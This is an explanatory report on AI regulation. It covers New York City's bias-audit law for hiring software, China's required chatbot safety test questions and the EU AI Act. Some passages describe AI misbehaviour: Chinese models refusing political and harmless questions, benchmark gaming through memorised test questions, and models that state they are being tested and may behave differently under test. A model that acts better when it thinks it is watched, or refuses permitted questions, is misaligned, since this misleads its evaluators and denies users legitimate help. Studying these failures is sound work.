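In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

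| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Most of the employers came from a list of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample is weak evidence about shops or restaurants. The researchers also added employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the 5% figure. On the other hand, the students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices employers sent only to applicants.

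The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites may not all have broken the law. An employer may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding an unfavourable result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The 18 audits found would mean 45% compliance if the law covered 40 of the 391 employers, but only 6% if it covered 300.

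Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may have been right. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* says employers can properly consider themselves exempt if human managers play the predominant role in decisions.

The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues counted were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

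Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case can cost far more. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and the law offers it no protection in return.

In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This could be consistent with Wright and colleagues' sample, where only 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8, because each audit can report many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and they are spread at random, about half of all audits with 30 ratios would contain at least one.

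### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints in that time, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, only three were routed correctly. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

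A working hotline might not have produced many more complaints. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* points out that applicants often don't know that software screened them. To complain, a rejected applicant would have to suspect that the employer had used a tool, work out that the law covered it, and notice that the audit was missing.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, but the gap suggests that DCWP's reviewers missed a lot. The reviewers had not used DCWP's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology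 office.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. To find a company that had ignored the law, it would have had to ask companies without audits what software they used.

The department agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why it received so few complaints. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because a department that waits for complaints through a faulty hotline is unlikely to see such evidence. Timko and Schmidt,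 who report this reply, work for DCI, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

### What changed in 2026

The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission who took the job around the start of 2026. In October, he set out a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that a new research division will help it run complex investigations. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools.

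This may not have reached Local Law 144. Levine's early work has focused on matters such as pricing and subscriptions, and no one has publicly confirmed a fine under the law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in mid-2025.

Since January 2026, Illinois law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited them from using it in a discriminatory way, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer can therefore violate the Illinois law through its tool's effects, whereas it can comply with New York City's Local Law 144 by publishing even a very poor impact ratio.

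New York's approach relies on other anti-discrimination laws to make a bad ratio a legal risk for employers, and the federal protections are weakening. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the rule against disparate impact, which lets people challenge a hiring practice that excludes one group more than another, even if the employer didn't intend it. Employers who are less afraid of a federal case might be more willing to publish low ratios, but they would also have less reason to improve them.

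### Has hiring become fairer?

Nobody has measured whether the law reduced discrimination in hiring. Wright and colleagues argue that outsiders can't measure this from the published audits, because they don't know which employers use the tools or which results are missing.

Comparing the same employers' audits over time hasn't clearly shown whether their hiring tools have become fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports reused data from the same period as the earlier ones. Few gave enough detail to show whether the vendor had changed the tool, so a better ratio could reflect a fairer tool or just a different group of applicants.

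The law may have led some employers to stop using the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Applicants for those jobs avoid any bias in the tool, but human recruiters judge them instead and may be more or less biased. The law doesn't require audits of human decisions, so it produces no audit results for recruiters to compare with the tool's.

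A better study would compare hiring records from New York and similar cities before and after July 2023, though it could miss improvements that vendors made everywhere.

### The case for a flawed first law

Wright and colleagues still see value in the law, which they think is most likely to work by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country, passed in the absence of broad national legislation. Before the law, almost no public data existed on how these tools treated different groups. Critics know about the random test data and the missing applicants because the law made employers publish some information.

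The law has also created business for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms and 22 tool vendors in their collection. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built to automate the required tests. This should make audits cheaper, but they will still miss the same problems because the software calculates the same ratio. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

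Vendors may matter more than individual employers, because a vendor that fixes its tool fixes it for every customer. Within a month of the law taking effect, Wright and colleagues had found five vendors that had published audits the law didn't require, probably because their customers wanted them. But a vendor can use an audit as advertising. One wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. There is no good evidence yet on how often vendors have changed a tool because of an audit.

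Several of the law's problems have fairly simple remedies. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool. Registration could also apply to outside audits of frontier developers. With both changes, an inspector who found an employer using a scoring or ranking tool without a registered audit would know that the employer had broken the law.

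## China's required test questions for AI chatbots

China sets passing scores for AI chatbots, whereas New York City tells auditors how to measure bias in hiring software but sets no passing score. Before launching a chatbot to the public in China, a company must test the model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The company writes the questions itself, on topics the government chooses.

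### Filing a chatbot

The legal basis for the required test questions is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a company that develops a model or uses one internally without offering it to the public.

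Providers must uphold "core socialist values", which rules out, for example, content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system or harms the nation's image. They must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, regulators can suspend the service.

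The measures don't specify what the assessment should test. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the details in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The document lets a company assess itself or hire someone else to do it. The company submits the report with its filing.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has the same test numbers and took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it, so some of the companies that have to pass the tests helped design them.

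### The 31 risks

The standard sorts the risks into five groups and recommends a minimum number of questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Revealing trade secrets | 20 |
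| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | 20 |

The question bank should contain at least 2,000 questions and cover every language and type of output the service offers. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so the company can decide which risks the other 870 cover. The company should update the bank at least once a month.

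For the main test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the answers. In another test of at least 1,000 questions, software judges the answers. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The rule applies to the model's own output, so a company can't reach 90% by filtering out bad answers afterwards.

A chatbot could do well on this test by refusing to answer almost everything, so the standard adds two banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse the questions in the first bank, which cover the 17 risks in the first two groups. It must answer those in the second, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. A request for a leaflet urging people to overthrow the government would belong in the first bank, and a question about how China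 chooses its legislature could go in the second.

The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second.

The 90% pass rate is a requirement in both documents, but the size of each question bank and the monthly update were only recommendations in 2024. The 2025 standard puts both, along with the two refusal rates, in an appendix of reference methods.

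### A model that refuses too much

Suppose a company blocks every question that mentions a long list of politically sensitive words. Its chatbot gets these invented results:

| Test | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged by people | 930 of 1,000 safe (93%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Answers judged by software | 940 of 1,000 safe (94%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Questions it must refuse | 291 of 300 refused (97%) | At least 95% | Pass |
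| Questions it must answer | 24 of 300 refused (8%) | At most 5% | Fail |

The model fails because it refuses too many ordinary questions. If the company shortens the list of words, the model might refuse only 12 ordinary questions, or 4%. But if it then refuses only 282 of the questions in the third test, or 94%, it fails that test instead. To pass both tests, the company has to teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart.

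One weakness of the main test is that its required 90% pass rate covers all the risks together. In a bank of 2,000 questions, only 20 have to concern danger to someone's physical or mental health. About ten of those would appear in a random sample of 1,000. A model could give harmful answers to all ten, and to 90 other questions, and still pass. A separate pass rate for each risk would prevent this.

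### Annotators and managers

The standard also regulates annotators, the people who label examples for training the model. A company must train and test them, and let only those who pass do the work. It must also retest them periodically and be able to suspend or withdraw their permission. This personnel requirement is much weaker than a licence because the company sets the exam and decides who passes.

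Each labelling task requires two people, one to label the data and another to review it. The reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer, but only has to check a sample of the labels used to teach it other skills.

The company must also sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must sample the data again after collecting it. It must have a procedure for repeating its safety assessment after an important update to the model.

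Under the 2024 document, the company carries out its own assessment, which three senior managers must sign: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person responsible for checking its legality. Their signatures assign responsibility much as an engineer's seal does, but none of the three needs an engineering licence.

The company can also report that it doesn't meet a provision, but it has to explain why. It may argue that another measure is equally safe or describe how it plans to comply. The report then concludes that the company partially meets the requirements. TC260 set no rule on whether the regulator should accept such a filing, so a failed test doesn't automatically keep a chatbot off the market.

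### More than 1,200 filed services

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of completed filings. Another 955 apps had completed a simpler registration with local offices, open to apps that use a model already on file. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, put the totals in November 2025 at 611 services and 306 apps. In about a year, the number of filed services doubled and that of registered apps tripled.

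These figures show that many companies file as required, but not how demanding the tests are, because the notice omits the companies' scores and the number of rejected applications. The Georgetown University centre that translated the 2025 standard doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

Chinese regulators check chatbots themselves, at least for political content. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), cite a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised teams from the internet regulator audited models, focusing on their answers to politically sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported that the technology company 360 and others had become better at blocking political and pornographic content. New York City enforced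 its rules on hiring software much less actively, waiting for complaints.

### Political censorship

Chinese models refuse far more political questions than American ones. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 separate conversations with each. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that China has censored online. When the researchers asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%.

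Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models whose accuracy the researchers measured.

It is harder to show that the 2023 measures caused this, because Chinese models learn partly from an internet that the government had censored for decades. American models can also be influenced by this censorship. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports that two of them, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government when researchers used Chinese rather than English.

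But training data probably can't explain the whole gap. Pan and Xu found that switching from Chinese to English changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap was also much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions about politics.

ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the measures took effect. This timing also suggests that the measures may have increased refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that ChatGLM's academic origins could explain the difference too, and they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

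The refusals make up a small share of responses in ordinary use. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models from July to September 2025 and found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts overall in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The topics it refused included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

Filters can also block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions praising Mao Zedong stand nearby. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Chinese models refused only 18 times in 23,736 attempts, but no other country's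 models refused any of the questions. The Chinese standard directs companies to answer questions like these.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The list of 31 risks does not specifically include cyberattacks or biological weapons. A tester could count instructions for a weapon as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but a company can build a complete question bank without requesting such instructions.

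The 2024 document told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for models that could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it included no test or pass rate for these dangers, and the 2025 standard has no equivalent instruction.

Independent tests suggest that controlling political content doesn't guarantee protection against severe harm. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the models were far more vulnerable than American ones to "jailbreaking", or wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. They also repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in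 Chinese.

In July 2026, CAISI (2026) published results for GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits (ways of using a software flaw to attack a system), and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But the model appeared harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, helped draft the 2024 requirements under its former name, Zhipu AI.

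CAISI is not neutral. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, the US commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, which houses CAISI. The GLM-5.2 results also don't show how Z.ai's public chatbot in China would respond, since the company may add filters there that a downloaded copy lacks. Anyone who runs their own copy can bypass its safeguards, and China's filing system covers only services offered to the public.

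Few other governments have published tests of Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured what the Moonshot model could do in a cyberattack, not how well its safeguards worked. A former US State Department official wrote in Just Security that this was UK AISI's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model, and complained that Chinese developers publish little about their own testing.

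Some Chinese companies are now taking precautions that the question banks don't require. In August 2026, the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai had delayed releasing the downloadable version of its next model, GLM-5.3, for safety reasons. The company also added systems to screen risky requests and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. An AI governance researcher in Beijing told the reporters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

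No study has compared severe misuse of Chinese chatbots before and after the filing rules. The tests show weak safeguards in some models, but they don't show whether those safeguards would have been even weaker without the rules.

### Why fixed tests age

A test question is most informative when it wasn't in the model's training data. If the question and its answer were there, the model may answer correctly from memory. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Developers can also do it deliberately, much as carmakers tuned their cars for the emissions test.

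The Chinese standard comes close to encouraging companies to train their models on the test questions. It suggests that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then retest it. Training on risky questions is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the standard doesn't require companies to keep those questions out of the final test.

Monthly updates help only if enough of the questions change, and the standard sets no minimum. Suppose a company trains its model on all 2,000 questions, after which it answers 99% of them safely but only 80% of new ones. The company then replaces 100 questions. The model's expected score on the updated bank is

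(1,900 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.80) / 2,000 = 98%

The model passes easily, although it would fail a test of only new questions. Regulators could detect this by asking their own secret questions. That would also stop a company from passing by writing an easy question bank, and it would make scores comparable between companies.

Even a well-known, carefully made benchmark can stop being useful. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create in 2024, contains 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model that has memorized the original solution can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail, so a higher score may reflect memory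 rather than skill.

If a law had required developers to report their SWE-bench Verified scores, they would have had to keep doing so until someone amended the law. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by requiring evaluations of the most capable models without naming a particular test. China's approach partly avoids it too, since companies can replace the questions without waiting for a new standard.

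Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum, which researchers call saturation. If one chatbot gives 990 safe answers out of 1,000 and another gives 995, the difference could easily be due to chance. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 questions still has about a 90% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 random ones. If users ask it a million similar questions a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers.

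Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer versions of Anthropic's Claude attacked a software project less often than an earlier version did, but more often stated that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave well partly because they treat the situation as a test. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the emissions test.

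New, secret questions reduce the problem of memorised answers, but a model may still identify them as test questions. Regulators would also need evidence from ordinary use, like the data Europe now collects from fuel meters in cars. For a chatbot, that could mean examining a random sample of real conversations while protecting users' privacy.

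## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for personnel, processes and tools. The EU published it in July 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. They cover any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In July 2026 the EU weakened one of the personnel requirements. It also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards meant to explain them weren't ready.

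The Act calls a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name a provider, and an organisation that uses the system a deployer. Most of its detailed duties concern high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, education and policing. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have separate rules.

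| Duty | Kind of requirement | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Personnel | Providers and deployers of any AI system | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Competent human overseers (Articles 14 and 26) | Personnel | Deployers of high-risk systems, with providers designing for oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Process | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
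| Quality management (Article 17) | Process | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Evaluation with standardised protocols and tools (Article 55) | Tool | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

Where the table gives two dates, the earlier one is for listed purposes and the later one for regulated products.

### Training staff and choosing overseers

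Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this duty and have governments encourage training instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final amendment, kept a duty on companies but made it easier to meet. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

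Suppose a recruitment agency gives its 40 recruiters an hour's training on a program that scores applicants, and 25 of them still think a score of 80 means an 80% chance of doing the job well. A regulator could have argued under the old wording that the agency's staff didn't know enough, but under the new wording the agency can reply that it provided training. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by saying that a strict duty didn't suit every company and particularly burdened smaller ones.

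The rules on human oversight are more demanding. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, overrule their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for instance by their face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police and border work.

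Authority matters because an overseer who can't reject the system's recommendation can't prevent much harm. Under the Act, the deployer decides who is competent, and the overseer needs no licence or official exam. The Act also lacks the protection from dismissal that NiFhaolain and colleagues proposed for their AI Architects.

### Managing risk and quality

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to list the foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse. The provider must then reduce those risks, test the system, and repeat the process as the provider learns how the system behaves in use. Article 17 requires a written quality management system that covers design, testing, data, incident reporting and who is accountable for what.

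The EU AI Act requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but it lets the providers choose both. This is management-based regulation of the kind that Coglianese and Lazer described. New York City's law on hiring software, by contrast, specifies the metric but not the threshold.

Providers also do most of the compliance checks themselves. Among systems with a listed purpose, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can require approval from an outside body. The provider of a hiring program, for example, assesses the program's compliance and signs a declaration. The *Digital Omnibus* lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, an option previously open only to the very smallest.

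The rules for listed purposes now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028, which are 16 months and a year later than planned. Many systems will have longer, because a provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

A company could therefore release a hiring program in November 2027 and sell it to new customers for years. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to release early and put off major improvements, including ones that would make the program fairer.

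### How a standard becomes a safe harbour

Article 10 requires training data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", but doesn't specify how much data to collect. The EU usually fills in such details through harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Committees of experts draft it and send it to national standards bodies for comment. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

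The citation gives the standard its legal effect. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A company can comply in another way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough. American aviation regulators treat DO-178C similarly.

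The first standard for the AI Act took more than three years to produce. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They adopted the first, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

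CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to show that they meet Article 17. The other standards are still in development. A draft of the risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. For now, companies have an official standard for organising their quality checks but none for deciding whether their data are good enough.

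The EU said it postponed the high-risk rules because standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Member states were supposed to name a single point of contact for market surveillance by August 2025, but *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

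### A hiring program with faulty data

A hypothetical company sells a program that ranks job applicants by how likely they are to stay for two years. It trains the program on the records of 10,000 former employees, 6,000 men and 4,000 women. 70% of each group actually stayed, but the payroll system recorded long parental leave as a resignation, which affected 800 of the women who stayed and 100 of the men who did.

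| | Employees | Actually stayed | Recorded as staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,000 | 4,200 (70%) | 4,100 (68%) |
| Women | 4,000 | 2,800 (70%) | 2,000 (50%) |

The program learns that women tend to leave. Even if the company removes the applicants' sex from the data, the program may mark down people who have had a career break or work part-time.

An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. If the company trains the program on 8,000 of the records and tests it on the other 2,000, the test records will contain the same error, so the program will score well by predicting that women will leave. Checking whether the data are representative wouldn't help much either, because the records may include the right proportion of women.

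Article 10 offers the best chance of catching the fault before the program goes on sale. It requires the provider to examine where its data came from, how people labelled them and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. Someone who compares the two recorded rates, 68% and 50%, should ask why they differ. They can easily find the mistake by asking the payroll department, but it will remain if they assume that women really do leave more often.

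The tests under Article 9 could also catch it, depending on the metric. Suppose the program recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female ones. The impact ratio would be 0.67, so a company that had chosen a minimum of 0.8, as in the American four-fifths rule, would have to investigate. The program would pass if the company had set only a threshold for accuracy.

The remaining duties are less likely to find the fault in time:

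| Duty | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | Indirect: it can ensure that someone does the data check and records the answer |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Low: general training doesn't reveal an error in a supplier's data |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Low: a recruiter who sees one vacancy at a time may not notice a pattern |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Moderate, but only after the program has ranked many applicants |

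Human oversight is weak here because each decision can look reasonable. If the program recommends four men and one woman for a job, the recruiter cannot tell whether that reflects the applicants or the payroll error. Someone at the company who compared results from 5,000 applications would see the pattern easily.

A rejected applicant might also uncover it. People can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system with a listed purpose, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. If the explanation mentioned a career break, the applicant might ask why that mattered. If the program had broken EU discrimination law, the company would probably have to report this as a serious incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus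 on AI* (2026), includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The fault would be harder to find if it affected an ethnic minority. EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, so the company might not know which applicants belonged to that minority. The Act lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias when no other data, including artificial data, would work. They must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The *Digital Omnibus* extended this permission to deployers, so an employer could run the same check on its own applicants.

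### Evaluating the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models are the Act's equivalent of frontier developers. Article 55 requires them to evaluate the models with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, and to run adversarial tests. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

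The official tools that Article 55 appears to require don't exist. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not even asked for standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Instead, the Commission refers companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

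The safety chapter turns Article 55 into a series of steps. A developer first writes a safety framework that describes levels of risk and what the developer will do if a model reaches each one. For each model, the developer must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model.

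Suppose the developer is assessing the risk of cyberattacks. It gathers evidence on how attackers work, tests what the model can do, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must be rigorous enough for others to trust, and the testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities. The developer then compares the result with the risk levels in its framework, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

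The code also normally calls for independent outside evaluators. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

In practice, the code makes Article 55 a process requirement. Developers can replace an outdated test, but two companies may measure the same danger differently, so the AI Office can't simply compare their scores. It has to judge whether each company chose good tests.

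The code also deals with people, though it doesn't require licences. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Assigning these responsibilities could prevent a gap like the one at Columbia Gas, where nobody had the job of moving the sensing lines.

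Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not give it the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions more than 180 organisations, which signed a different code, on transparency about AI-generated content.

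### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

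The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says it now expects providers to have their documents ready. The office is not known to have fined anyone under these rules.

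It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on someone else's model, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful, because an engineer at an AI company can see whether the company skipped a test, while job applicants in New York City often couldn't tell that an employer had broken the rules.

The office may not have enough people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Reading a developer's safety report takes far less work than repeating its evaluations, so a small team will be tempted to rely on the report. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing, and the *Digital Omnibus* says the Commission should give it enough permanent technical experts.

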